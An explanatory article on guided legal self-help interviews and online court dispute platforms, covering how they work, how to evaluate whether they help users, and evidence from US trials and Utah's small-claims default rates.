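# What deployed legal self-help and online tribunal systems show about guided automated advice

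## What guided legal advice systems are and how they work

A guided legal advice system is software that asks a person with a legal problem a series of questions. It uses the answers to explain the law on their situation, complete a letter or court form, or take them into an online process where the dispute can be resolved. Courts, tribunals and legal aid bodies run these systems mainly for self-represented people, who bring or defend a case without a lawyer. English courts call them litigants in person, and American courts call them pro se litigants. The established systems are rule-based, meaning that people wrote the rules in advance and every output follows from them.

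### Why so many people have no lawyer

People accused of a crime in the United States have a constitutional right to a lawyer, but with narrow exceptions this right doesn't cover people sued by a landlord or credit card company, who must pay for a lawyer or find a free one. Free lawyers are scarce. Legal aid organisations turn away 49% of the eligible people who come to them, according to *LSC says $2 billion needed*, a summary of the April 2026 budget request from the Legal Services Corporation, the country's largest funder of civil legal aid. A family of four is eligible only if its income is $41,250 or less.

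Going to court without a lawyer used to be unusual. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (Greacen, 2022) cites a count from New Haven, Connecticut, in the mid-1970s, when people without lawyers filed 2.5% of uncontested divorces. In recent studies, 76% of non-family civil cases in state courts had at least one self-represented party. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one covers divorces in a single town and the other a national mix of lawsuits, but self-representation has almost certainly become more common.

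The person without a lawyer is usually the one being sued. Fewer than 4% of people sued over a debt have a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them do, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). The gap is smaller in England and Wales. Of the claims that defendants contested there in the last quarter of 2025, both sides had a lawyer in 39%, only the claimant did in 41%, and only the defendant did in 3%, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

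Those English figures cover people who answered the claim, but most people who lose never do. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other did not respond or appear. Courts in England and Wales entered 1,118,000 of them in 2025, which was 93% of all county court judgments. The Law Gazette reported a share of 94% for April to June 2026. In the American jurisdictions that keep data, more than 70% of debt suits ended in default judgments over the decade covered by Pew Charitable Trusts' *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (2020).

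The court enters such a judgment without considering the facts of the claim. The creditor can then take money from the person's wages or bank account (garnishment) or seize property. Interest and court fees can exceed the original debt. Pew Charitable Trusts describe a woman in Michigan who lost a quarter of her wages for over eight weeks because of a five-year-old utility bill she did not know she owed.

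Defendants who don't respond also lose defences they could have raised. Every American state sets a time limit for suing over a debt, from three years in Mississippi to ten in Rhode Island, but the defendant generally has to raise it. Many defendants do owe the money, but nobody checks. The Journalist's Resource describes a study of 88 randomly chosen suits by debt buyers in Connecticut. None met all the state's documentation requirements, yet most ended in a default judgment.

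Paperwork is part of the obstacle. In many states, a defendant has to file a formal written answer by a tight deadline, sometimes with a fee of hundreds of dollars, before the court will set a hearing date. Software can explain the deadline and write the answer, though it cannot waive the fee.

### The kinds of system in use

The basic component of a guided legal advice system is the guided interview. It is a fixed series of questions, each depending on earlier answers, that ends in tailored information or a completed form. If it ends in information, users get a page about their own situation, such as which deadline applies and what the next steps are, and must then act on it themselves.

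Other guided interviews also produce the document, a process lawyers call document assembly. The best-known American tool for this is A2J Author, which legal aid lawyers and court staff use to build interviews without writing software from scratch. *A2J Author, Legal Aid Organizations, and Courts* (Frank, 2017), written by an employee of the organisation that makes the tool, describes how these interviews work. A cartoon guide leads the user along a path to a courthouse, with one question at a time and pop-up explanations. The software saves the answers in a file and usually passes it to a template, which puts each answer in the right place on the form. Some courts accept the finished form electronically.

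Online dispute resolution (ODR) is a court or tribunal process in which the parties negotiate, mediate or get a decision through a website. The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* describes the usual American sequence. The claimant logs in and enters the amount in dispute, a summary and the other side's contact details. The other side receives an email or letter inviting them to register. If they do, the two negotiate in something like a chatroom, and on most platforms either can ask for a trained mediator. If they reach an agreement, the software drafts a legal document for a judge to approve; otherwise, the case usually goes back to the ordinary court track. A few systems go further, such as British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which can decide the case.

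The participation rate, the share of intended users who actually use a system, is much harder to raise for an ODR platform than for an interview, because a negotiation needs two willing users rather than one.

### A withheld deposit, step by step

Take an invented tenant in an invented state. The law there gives a landlord 21 days from the day the tenant returns the keys to pay back the deposit or send a written list of deductions. If the 21st day is a weekend or public holiday, the deadline moves to the next working day. A landlord who misses it must return the whole deposit. (Real periods normally run from 14 to 30 days depending on the state, according to a form letter from UC Merced; California's is 21.)

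The tenant paid a $1,200 deposit and returned the keys on Friday 29 May 2026. On 30 June she has received none of the deposit back, and she opens a guided interview.

| Question | Her answer | Where other answers lead |
|---|---|---|
| Was the home in this state? | Yes | "No" ends the interview with a link to other states' rules |
| Have you returned the keys, and when? | Yes, 29 May | "Not yet" ends it with a note that the 21 days have not started |
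| Do you owe any rent? | No | "Yes" ends it with a referral to a lawyer |
| How much was the deposit, and how much have you had back? | $1,200 and $0 | Full repayment ends it, with nothing left to claim |
| Has the landlord sent a list of deductions, and when? | No | A list sent in time opens questions about each deduction |

The software now applies the deadline rule. Twenty-one days after 29 May is Friday 19 June, a public holiday in this state, so the deadline moves to Monday 22 June. If she had opened the interview before then, it would have ended with the date and a suggestion to come back. But the deadline has passed and, according to her answers, the landlord has sent no list. The sum due is the deposit less anything repaid. The landlord has repaid nothing, so she is due the full $1,200. The software puts these values into a template to produce a letter in which she states the date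 she returned the keys, the deadline and the amount, and gives the landlord 14 days to pay before she sues.

Real interviews look much like this. LawHelpMN's *Security Deposit Demand Letter*, for tenants in Minnesota, calculates the sum owed with interest and writes the letter. It should take under 20 minutes. MontanaLawHelp warns users that its program may tell them to talk to a lawyer, like the exit for rent arrears above. California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California* puts the demand letter before a small claims suit, and some states require one before the tenant can sue. On an ODR platform, the same answers would open a case, and the landlord might log in and offer $800.

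The invented interview has seven endings. Five stop without a letter, one produces a letter for the whole balance, and one produces a letter about disputed deductions. The dates and sums could be anything, but a lawyer could read every question and ending in an afternoon, and a tester could try the deadline rule on a few dozen awkward dates.

Suppose the person who wrote the rules left out the part about weekends and holidays. The software sets the deadline at 19 June. A landlord who posts his list on Monday 22 June is in time, but the tenant's letter accuses him of being late and demands everything. This is a rule error, meaning a fault in the system's own rules or calculations that repeats for every user in the same position. If tenants return keys evenly through the week, at least two in seven get the wrong deadline. Most would never find out, because the error matters only when the landlord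 replies between the false deadline and the true one. The fault could therefore go unnoticed for years, although one correction would fix it for everybody.

Suppose the rules are right, but on 12 June the landlord had emailed: "Keeping $500 for the oven and $700 for the carpet." The tenant read this as rudeness and did not think of it as a list, so she answered "No". This is an input error, in which a correct rule produces a wrong result because the user gave a wrong answer. She demands $1,200 for a missed deadline, but the landlord met the deadline, and her real dispute is over the deductions for the oven and carpet.

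The fault may not be all hers. Adding "including by email or text" to the question might have prevented the error. MontanaLawHelp asks users to have ready the date they "moved out and/or [their] lease ended", but for many tenants those are two different days. When many people make the same error on the same question, the wording is partly the cause.

Either way, a wrong letter is now on her screen. If she sends it, that is over-reliance, which means following wrong advice. Researchers can measure it as the share of wrong advice that users follow. Error detection means that the user, the operator, the other party or a court notices a wrong output. Here the landlord is the most likely to notice, since he has a copy of the email. The tenant used the software because she did not know the law, so she would struggle to spot a mistake in the letter.

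### The same tenant and a generative assistant

A generative assistant uses a large language model to write a new answer to each question. A tenant types "my landlord kept my deposit, what can I do?" and gets a few paragraphs back, perhaps with a draft letter. The assistant doesn't follow a fixed sequence of questions. A good one may well prompt her for her state and the date she returned the keys, and may count the days since then correctly. It may also assume a state or answer in general terms, and a small change in her wording can change the answer.

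One advantage of free text is that she can paste in the email about the oven and the carpet, which the guided interview had no box for. The assistant may identify it as a list of deductions. Someone who cannot sort her situation into a form's categories could do better by describing it.

With a generative assistant, the operator no longer has a finite list of answers to check. Nobody can read every answer the assistant might give about deposits, because the answers do not exist until people ask, so a tester can only sample them. Faults also no longer divide neatly into false information from the tenant and wrongly written rules, because an answer can be wrong without either. One such fault is a hallucination, which is invented content presented as real, such as a court case that does not exist. An operator who finds one cannot delete a line and be sure that the next user will not see it.

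Courts find it hard to tell how many filings are written with AI. Diane Robinson of the National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, told The Journalist's Resource that if an AI-written petition is sufficient and contains no hallucinations, the court doesn't know how it was written and has no real way to track it.

### Legal information and legal advice

A guided interview could end by telling the user to sue, but court systems in particular avoid this because of a rule that predates the software. American clerks' offices used to display signs forbidding staff to give legal advice. In *No Legal Advice From Court Personnel* (1995), Greacen examined what those signs meant. The rule came from laws against practising law without a licence, but appellate judges had declined to define the practice of law. Clerks therefore could not tell what the rule prohibited, and many withheld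 help to be safe.

Greacen proposed that the court's duty to be impartial should set the limit on what court staff may say. Staff may tell either side what the options are and how to carry them out, but must leave the choice to the person. As a working test, questions that begin with who, what, when, where or how are requests for information, and questions that contain "should" or "whether" are requests for advice. By 2022, Greacen counted 38 states and the District of Columbia with policies or training based on the distinction between information and advice.

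Designers of court software adopted the same distinction between legal information and advice. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Offers a New Way to Access Local Courts* lists legal information "without giving advice" among the functions of a court platform. So the tenant can learn that the deadline was 22 June and that she may write or sue, but not whether to take the $800, which is probably what she most wants to know.

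The line between legal information and legal advice is least clear when a guided interview applies a rule to one person's facts. *Legal advice vs. legal information*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), treats advice as strategy, which would make a calculated sum information. Greacen likewise accepts that staff may work out deadlines. But Illinois Courts' *Deskcard Info to Patrons* (2025) defines advice as guidance on a person's rights and obligations "in light of their unique facts and circumstances", and a screen that reads "your landlord owes you $1,200" fits that definition fairly well. In the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, the law society's 2022 guidelines explicitly include "an automated service" among the permitted providers of legal information, provided that users get no recommendation and are warned to consult a lawyer.

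Staying neutral can mean withholding advice that would help users. Maryland's court self-help staff do give brief tactical advice, and Greacen, who observed them, thought people were better off for it. But he could not reconcile the practice with a court's impartiality.

### Where the systems came from

Online dispute resolution (ODR) began in commerce. In 1998 two legal scholars at the University of Massachusetts, Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin, founded a centre to study online disputes (NCTDR), and eBay soon asked it to try mediating between buyers and sellers. A link to the service went up on eBay's site in March 1999. NCTDR's *History* reports over 150 disputes in the first two weeks, while Katsh recalls about 200 in an interview for the Civil Justice Council, *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*. By 2010 eBay was handling more than sixty million disputes a year. eBay had an advantage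 over courts because both parties already had accounts on the site.

Document assembly for courts developed separately. Around 2001, a team from Chicago-Kent College of Law and the Illinois Institute of Technology's design school watched self-represented people in five courthouses and concluded that filling in forms was a major barrier. The team built a prototype interview for simple joint divorces in Illinois, which worked but was slow and expensive to make. In 2004, the college and the Center for Computer-Assisted Legal Instruction (CALI) created A2J Author so that others could build such interviews cheaply. Frank counted over 1,000 of them in 42 states by 2017. CALI's *A2J Author* page now gives totals of more than 4 million people and 2.6 million documents, but these totals don't show how people's cases turned out.

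Commercial online dispute resolution (ODR) reached the courts through Modria, a company spun off from eBay and PayPal. Tyler Technologies, which sells court software, bought Modria in 2017. The municipal court of Franklin County, Ohio, was the first American court with an ODR system and was still the only one in 2016. By the end of 2019, 66 courts in 12 states had one, and the pandemic led more courts to adopt them.

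The most ambitious early platform was the Dutch Rechtwijzer, which the non-profit HiiL began developing in 2006, according to one of its developers in the Civil Justice Council's *Innovation in ODR (video extract)*. Version 2.0 handled what he called relational disputes, above all divorce. HiiL's 2017 post-mortem, *Rechtwijzer*, explains how it worked. One partner completed a diagnosis and an intake interview, and the software then invited the other to do the same. The couple worked through children, housing, money and maintenance topic by topic, with the legal rules on screen, and a neutral lawyer reviewed the agreement. The platform ran on Modria's software, and the Dutch legal aid board offered it to the public.

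Users rated the platform 7.7 out of 10 on average, and over 70% found the process fair to a great or very great extent. These figures come from HiiL, the platform's maker, which concedes that users selected themselves. Couples who can both agree to log in presumably have easier divorces. Nearly 60% of those who started a case got their partner to join and finished. But few couples started one. According to Reiling's blog, about 250 couples had used it by 2016, and HiiL put the platform's share of Dutch separations at 2 to 3%. In March 2017 the project partners announced the end of their cooperation, and a new organisation was set up to build a successor.

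HiiL offered several explanations, including its own failings and legal aid boards that spent 80 to 95% of their budgets on lawyers. Its staff argued most about how to get the other party to take part. Some thought that people in a conflict will not join a voluntary process in large numbers, however pleasant it is, and that a platform needs the kind of pressure a court can apply by ruling against whoever stays away. Others wanted to keep making the process easier and more attractive. HiiL admitted that it did not know whether a platform for two people in conflict could survive without government backing.

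## Measuring whether a system helps the people who use it

Rechtwijzer got good ratings and handled a small share of Dutch separations, but neither fact shows whether couples got better divorces than they would have without it. Courts and legal aid bodies publish many other figures about their systems, but the ones that are easiest to collect tend to be the weakest evidence of whether the systems help users.

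### What each measure misses

The table runs from the weakest evidence that a system helps people to the strongest.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | People found the site | Whether they had a legal problem or left after one screen |
| Completed interviews | People reached the last question | Whether their answers were right and whether they sent the letter or form |
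| Satisfaction | Users liked the experience | Everyone who gave up, and whether the advice was correct |
| Accepted filings | The court took the form | Whether the form raised the right defence |
| Default rate | More defendants responded or appeared | What happened to them afterwards |
| Time to resolution | Cases ended sooner | Whether they ended sooner because one side gave in |
| Substantive result | Who kept the home, or who paid how much | Whether the law entitled them to it |
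| Legal correctness | The result fitted the law and the facts | Very little, but checking is slow and lawyers may disagree |

User satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of advice because few users can check it. Abel's *Evidence-Based Access to Justice* (2010) quotes the legal aid researcher Richard Moorhead, who wrote that clients' viewpoints reveal "very little about the key issues for quality, such as correct advice". The tenant whose letter wrongly demanded $1,200 would probably have been pleased with it before her landlord replied.

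Accepted filings and default rates come from court records rather than opinion, but they can look excellent even when people lose their cases. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) studied a Massachusetts eviction court. Tenants filed a written answer in over 80% of the cases that reached court, and only one case ended in a judgment against someone who never appeared, yet about two thirds of the people in the study lost their homes. LegalAidResearch summarises a non-randomised study of a California court, where helping tenants draft their answers had no measurable effect on how their cases ended.

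Speed is hard to interpret because delay hurts one side and helps the other. A Massachusetts tenant who sends the landlord formal requests for evidence by the deadline gets an automatic two-week postponement. If a guided interview taught more tenants to do this, cases would take longer and the court's statistics would look worse.

Even the substantive result can mislead. If the landlord had given in and paid the $1,200, an evaluator would have recorded a win, although the law didn't entitle the tenant to that sum on those grounds. Evaluators can address this directly by having lawyers read a sample of finished cases, without knowing who used the system, and decide what the result should have been. Abel proposes a cheaper test of whether people who use a tool win and lose as often as people with competent lawyers. Courts already hold much of the data needed. But lawyers sometimes win cases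 that their clients ought to lose, and Abel concedes that a win is hard to define when each side gets part of what it wanted.

### One thousand defendants

Suppose creditors sue 1,000 people in a hypothetical court, which offers all of them an online process for answering the claim. One hundred people finish it, and 90 of them say in a survey that they are satisfied. The court can truthfully report either that 90% of users are satisfied or that the system reached and satisfied 9% of the 1,000 people it was meant for.

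The 90% satisfaction rate among people who finish is useful to whoever designs the screens. But the court owes all 1,000 people a fair chance to be heard, so it should care more about the share of them who finish and are satisfied, which is 9%. The two figures can move in opposite directions. If a plainer invitation raises the number who finish to 200, some of whom find the process harder, and 160 are satisfied, then satisfaction drops to 80%. But the share of all 1,000 who finish and are satisfied rises to 16%. A court that tracked only satisfaction would conclude that the system had got worse.

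The 9% still doesn't show that the system did any good. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 people would have lost by default without it. If all 100 who finished were among the 300 who would have answered on paper anyway, 700 people still default and the system has changed nothing. Comparing users with non-users would still make it look very effective, because none of the users default, while 700 of the 900 non-users (78%) do. If 60 of the 100 would otherwise have defaulted, the number of defaults falls to 640. The survey result could be 90% in both cases.

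Evaluators should count everyone who was offered the system, including those who ignored it. Statisticians call this an intention-to-treat analysis. Greiner and colleagues used it in Massachusetts, and they declined to compare tenants who accepted the legal aid organisation's help with tenants who didn't. Those who accepted may have been more motivated or better at dealing with forms, or may have had stronger cases.

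Counting everyone who was offered a system, including those who didn't use it, makes the measured effect smaller. If 100 people in 1,000 use a system, it cannot cut the default rate by more than 10 percentage points through its effect on them. Greiner and Pattanayak therefore separate the effect of offering help from the effect of using it, in a randomised study of unemployment benefit appeals. In the simplest case, researchers calculate the effect of use by dividing the difference in results between the two groups by the difference in use. If 10% of people use the system and the default rate falls by 6 points, the system saved 60% of its users from default. The calculation assumes that the offer does nothing for people who don't take it up, which would be false if, for example, the invitation reminded some of them to answer on paper.

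### Ways of finding out what the system changed

A user survey is the cheapest way to evaluate a system. It can identify confusing questions, but it leaves out people who abandoned the process and usually many who finished it. It also can't show how users would have fared without the system.

A before-and-after comparison is meant to show whether the system changed outcomes. If the invented court's default rate was 70% in the year before the launch and 64% in the year after, the system may have cut it by 6 points. But the rate could also have fallen because creditors stopped suing over their oldest debts that year, or because a new legal aid office opened. Abel mentions this design as a fallback for when random assignment is impossible.

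Difference-in-differences adds a second court that didn't get the system. If the default rate there fell from 72% to 68% over the same two years, 4 points of the fall in the first court probably had nothing to do with the software, and the estimate shrinks to 2 points. This works only if the two courts' rates would have changed by the same amount without the system. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years, but a single comparison court is still weak evidence because any change peculiar to that court affects the estimate.

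In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who is offered help, so the two groups differ only by chance in motivation, strength of case and every unrecorded factor. When there isn't enough help for everyone, a lottery is arguably as fair as any other way of rationing it, though denying help to half the people may look unfair.

Small trials miss modest effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in defaults from 70% to 64%, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about 960 people in each group. For a fall to 68%, it needs about 8,400. A system that few people use will need a trial on that larger scale. A trial's result also applies only to the court and software version tested, and the operator may have rewritten the software by the time the last case closes.

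### A simple divorce in Philadelphia

The Philadelphia divorce trial shows how far self-help can fall short of a lawyer even when the legal task is easy. Philadelphia VIP, a charity that matches poor people with volunteer lawyers, had the resources to look for a lawyer for only about 15% of the people who asked. From 2011, researchers used a lottery to assign 74 of 311 participants to the group for whom the charity tried to find a lawyer, according to Harvard Law School's *Breaking up is hard to do*. The other 237 got referrals to self-help materials or low-cost lawyers, and an offer to answer their questions by phone.

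Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues (2018), in *Trapped in Marriage*, report the results from court records:

| Outcome | Charity sought a lawyer | Self-help referral |
|---|---|---|
| Divorce case on file in Philadelphia within 18 months | 54.1% | 13.9% |
| Divorced in Philadelphia within three years | 45.9% | 8.9% |
| Case on file in Philadelphia or six other counties within 18 months | 60.8% | 36.3% |
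| Divorced in any of those counties within three years | 50.0% | 25.3% |

The Philadelphia rows overstate the gap somewhat, because many people in the self-help group filed in other counties, where they risked dismissal for filing in the wrong place. But the wider figures overstate how well self-help worked, because they include people who found a lawyer elsewhere and people whose spouse started the case. Only 12 of the 237 started their own case and got a divorce within three years without a lawyer, and only one of those 12 did so in Philadelphia.

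The obstacle was the procedure rather than the law. Pennsylvania handles custody and support separately from divorce, and 30 of the 37 divorces in the lawyer group only ended the marriage. Court clerks sent people to a law library, which sold a 166-page manual for $16.20 that was also free online. Staff at both the court and the library treated a question about which form to use as a request for legal advice and wouldn't answer it. One document was titled "Praecipe to Transmit the Record to the Prothonotary". At one stage, the instructions required people to collect a form from the court and type it on a typewriter without any mistakes. The charity's website had a version that people could fill in on a computer, but printing it required a colour printer, and few would have known to look there.

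*Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers* (Greiner, Degnan and colleagues, 2021) treats the difference a lawyer makes between the randomly assigned groups as a measure of the court's accessibility. If a court is accessible, a lawyer shouldn't make much difference to a simple divorce. Counting self-represented people in the courthouse would have missed the problem, since most of those who needed a divorce never got to the courthouse.

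The trial doesn't show how well a guided interview would have worked, because the self-help group had a manual and a phone number instead. An interview could have chosen the right form and explained the jargon, but people would still have faced the mandatory waiting periods. Under the instructions people received, the court would also have refused an interview's printout of the form that had to be completed on a typewriter.

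### Two eviction courts in Massachusetts

Researchers in Massachusetts compared full representation by a lawyer with help closer to what a guided interview provides. Two legal aid organisations ran clinics that taught the procedure to people facing eviction, mostly tenants. The clinics helped those already sued to complete an answer and requests for evidence from the landlord. In each study, a lottery then decided who would also be offered a lawyer for the whole case.

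In the District Court trial, 96% of the people who weren't offered full representation had no further legal help. In the Housing Court trial, the organisation referred people who didn't get that offer to a lawyer for the day, who would negotiate for them in the hallway and in mediation but not argue before the judge. About 56% of those whose cases reached court used a lawyer for the day. On average, people offered full representation got 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time, compared with an estimated 1.7 hours for the others.

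| | District Court, full lawyer offered | District Court, clinic only | Housing Court, full lawyer offered | Housing Court, clinic and referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 53 | 85 | 99 |
| Lost the home | 34% | 62% | 67% | 66% |
| Average saving, in months of rent | 9.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Demanded a jury trial | 81% | 74% | 18% | 9% |
| Motions per case before judgment | 1.4 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

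In the District Court, the offer of a lawyer cut the share of tenants who lost their homes by 28 percentage points. Tenants offered a lawyer also saved far more rent, though the savings varied so much that a few very large ones probably account for much of the average. In the Housing Court, the offer made no detectable difference. Greiner and colleagues estimate that its effect on keeping the home was between roughly 9 percentage points in one direction and 7 in the other. A simple calculation from the raw percentages gives a wider range, about 14 points in either direction, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

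One explanation is that the Housing Court's limited help worked as well as full representation by a lawyer. Greiner and colleagues raise this possibility but aren't fully convinced. If the limited help worked that well, one would expect both groups in that court to have kept their homes more often than the District Court tenants who had only been to a clinic, but they lost them about as often.

The organisations also found and screened their clients differently. The District Court organisation wrote to people after landlords sued them, and entered only cases where it thought a lawyer would change the result. In the Housing Court trial, people had to phone for help and attend a meeting, so those who took part may have been more capable than most and needed a lawyer less. The organisation there did little screening, which it thought explained the null result. Greiner and colleagues reply that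 if a lawyer could have improved the result in even some of its cases, a gap in outcomes should have appeared. This is only partly convincing, because a trial with 184 people could easily miss a small gap.

The Housing Court's procedures may have left lawyers little to do. Before seeing the judge, nearly everyone had to attend a mediation run by a court employee, who could investigate the facts, propose terms and predict how the judge would rule. The judge then pressed any remaining parties to settle. Only seven of the 137 cases that reached court had a hearing with evidence.

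Finally, the lawyers in the Housing Court avoided confrontation, while those in the District Court filed about eight times as many motions before judgment. Jury demands alone can't explain the District Court result, since tenants there without lawyers made them nearly as often. But a landlord may take the threat of a jury trial more seriously when a lawyer makes it.

A lottery within each court decided who was offered a lawyer, but people weren't randomly assigned to the courts, so the trials can't distinguish between these explanations. Greiner and colleagues describe their own comparison as speculation. An earlier trial in New York, which Abel describes, gives some support to the District Court result. Judges there issued final eviction judgments against about half of the tenants without lawyers and a third of those with lawyers.

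Both groups in each Massachusetts trial had access to help with forms, so neither trial measured what that help added or showed that it was useless. The District Court trial showed that a tenant with a completed answer but no lawyer can end up much worse off than a tenant with a lawyer.

### Trials of the software itself

The closest test of a guided interview against court outcomes comes from Arizona, where tenants facing eviction got a link to a website that let them look up their case, explore defences, sign up for text reminders and have the software fill in an answer and counterclaims. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*, this help had no effect on whether tenants attended court or on how cases ended overall. But the help made Hispanic tenants more likely to face a writ of restitution, the order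 that allows their removal, and made tenants of corporate landlords less likely to have their case dropped by the landlord.

The coalition campaigns for a right to a lawyer, so it has a reason to publicise failures of self-help. The results for particular groups also need repeating elsewhere, since researchers who compare enough groups will find some differences by chance. The overall result is harder to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. Perhaps few tenants opened the link, or perhaps they used the site and the answers it produced made little difference, as the Massachusetts experience would suggest.

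No randomised trial appears to have reported court outcomes for a generative assistant used by self-represented people, or for a guided interview separately from other help. Researchers have designed trials of related tools. The protocol *A legal dispute resolution intervention for patients with substance use disorders* describes a Michigan trial that gives half of the participating clients at two addiction treatment centres access to an online dispute resolution platform and hands-on training in using it. The researchers plan to follow both groups through administrative records for two years.

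A larger test of ways to get people into court is under way in Los Angeles. The randomised trial, registered as *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026), will measure how many tenants file an answer and how many lose by default, and is due to end in December 2027. Stanford University (2026) describes the help as a redesigned paper notice, text reminders and free remote access to court documents.

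The same Stanford researchers are piloting AI tools. One gathers information from people with a case and directs them to suitable legal help, so its effect will depend on how many people use it. Another helps court staff look for legal errors in default judgments before the court enters them, which could protect defendants who never open a letter or visit a website.

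## Getting defendants to take part: participation and default judgments

HiiL's staff never settled whether a platform can attract both sides of a dispute on its own or needs a court that will rule against whoever stays away. Three American court systems have taken different approaches with people sued over small debts. Utah orders defendants to log in, and those who don't can lose by default. Collin County, Texas, told both sides to log in but did nothing to those who didn't. Franklin County, Ohio, made participation optional.

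| | Utah | Collin County | Franklin County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | September 2018 | September 2019 | October 2016 |
| Usual plaintiff | Payday lenders, in the first pilot court | Creditors with lawyers | The city's income tax office |
| How defendants heard of the platform | Instructions on the third page of the summons packet | Email, text or letter, sent after they answered the claim | Postcard enclosed with the summons |
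| If they did not log in | The plaintiff could ask for a default judgment after 14 days | The case went to trial | The case went to trial |

### Utah's fourteen-day rule

The Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018) gives defendants 14 days from receiving the court papers to register on the platform or ask to be excused. The court excuses people who couldn't get online or take part without substantial difficulty or expense. Once both sides have registered, a neutral facilitator helps them negotiate by chat, normally for no more than 14 days. If they can't agree, the court holds a trial. If the defendant does nothing, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment for the whole claim.

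Plaintiffs have to register too, within seven days of filing. But forgetting is worse for defendants, because they then owe the money, while a plaintiff can usually file the claim again.

Utah's ordinary small claims courts also rule against defendants who miss their trial, but the online system changed what defendants had to do to avoid losing by default. Under the ordinary procedure, they had to go to a courthouse on a certain date, which most people understand even if they can't manage it. Under the online procedure, they had to find a web address in a bundle of papers and type it in.

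The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah’s Chatroom Justice Program* describes how Samantha Thompson fell behind on a payday loan in 2021 and received a summons. She looked in it for the date and place of her hearing, but it gave neither. She didn't find the instruction to register online, which was in the middle of the third of five pages, followed by a case-sensitive web address 55 characters long. The next page had a different address, 31 characters long. Four weeks later she learned that the court had entered judgment against her for $671.42 plus $324 in court fees, and had ordered the lender to take the money from her wages.

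Thompson didn't dispute the debt. She wanted a payment plan, and the chat was probably her best chance of getting one. According to Utah Courts' *Small Claims* page, a judge at trial can only decide whether defendants owe the money, and cannot let them pay in instalments. So even defendants with no defence can lose a chance at a payment plan by not logging in.

### Did defaults rise or fall?

In May 2019, eight months into the pilot, Utah Supreme Court justice Constandinos Himonas told a conference that early results showed the default rate had fallen from 71% to 54% and the share of defendants who engaged with their case had risen from 14% to 25% (Vogt, 2019, *Can Online 'Pajama Courts' Reshape Justice?*). Three years later, The Markup reported that defaults had gone up, based on its own analysis of court records from the two years before the launch in West Valley City and nearly two and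 a half years after it.

| Default rate | Before the platform | After |
|---|---|---|
| Himonas, pilot court | 71% | 54% |
| The Markup, West Valley City, all cases | 43% | 59% |
| The Markup, West Valley City, suits by businesses | 46% | 62% |
| The Markup, West Valley City, suits by individuals | about 20% | about 20% |
| The Markup, Orem, all cases | 51% | 46% |

When Himonas spoke, West Valley City was the only court in the pilot, so the top two rows should describe the same place. Their "after" figures are fairly close, but their "before" figures differ by 28 points.

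Himonas's baseline may have covered different cases. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform* (2022) gives a default rate of exactly 71% for debt cases in Utah's district courts in 2019. Himonas can't have taken the number from that data, since 2019 was less than half over at the time. But it shows how a baseline drawn from debt suits, or from another kind of court, could be far above the rate for all cases on one small claims docket. People sued by individuals default much less often, and individuals brought 17% of Utah's small claims in 2019 but less than 1% of its district court claims.

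The two calculations may also have divided by different totals. Suppose creditors file 1,000 claims, deliver the papers in 560, and win 330 by default. The default rate could reasonably be given as 33% of the claims filed or 59% of the claims served. Early reports on Utah did mix up such totals. Law360's *Utah's Online Dispute Platform Is Streamlining Small Claims* (2019) reported 1,021 claims filed by early April 2019 and returns of service in 573, or 56%, and called this a marked improvement on a baseline response rate of 15%. But a return of service proves only that somebody delivered the papers, whether or not the defendant responded.

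The early default rate could also have been low because the cases were so recent. A plaintiff has 120 days to serve the papers, and the defendant then has 14 days to register, so many claims filed in early 2019 couldn't yet have ended in default when Himonas spoke. If the courts counted those open cases in the total, the reported rate would have been lower than the eventual one.

The Markup's figures deserve more weight, because they cover a much longer period and it published its method and data. They are still a before-and-after comparison, and the "after" period includes most of a year of the pandemic. Very little of the increase in defaults came from businesses filing a larger share of the cases. The Markup calculated that there were 603 more defaults than there would have been at the old rate, and 583 of them came from the higher rate within business suits. A shift from lenient lenders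 to harsh ones doesn't seem to explain the increase either, because the default rate also rose in suits filed by Action Rent to Own, the company that sued Thompson, from 49% to 65%.

Orem's results are harder to explain, because its default rate fell by 5 points under the same rules and platform. In cases brought by the court's most frequent plaintiff, another payday lender, the rate fell from 72% to 62%. The Orem data cover only a year and a half of the platform's use and omit the 11 months just before it started, so the drop may be noise or reflect some local change. But if a confusing summons raised defaults in West Valley City, it should have raised them in Orem too. The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that defaults in West Valley City fell by 17 points, but it doesn't show how much of the rise there the platform caused.

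An official evaluation might have settled the matter. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) helped Utah choose the objectives for one. A summary from the ADR Institute of Canada lists "Reduce default rates" first, and also includes equalising the burden of a lawsuit between first-time and repeat parties. *NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (2020) reported fewer in-person hearings in cases that weren't resolved online, and that most cases ended an average of five weeks sooner, but it gave no default rate.

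Those findings are compatible with The Markup's, because a default judgment entered soon after the fourteenth day ends a case quickly and without a hearing. A platform that produced more default judgments would therefore do well on both measures. Brendan McCullagh, the judge in charge of West Valley City's court, didn't dispute the trend. "We wanted to drive that down," he told The Markup. "We have not achieved that yet."

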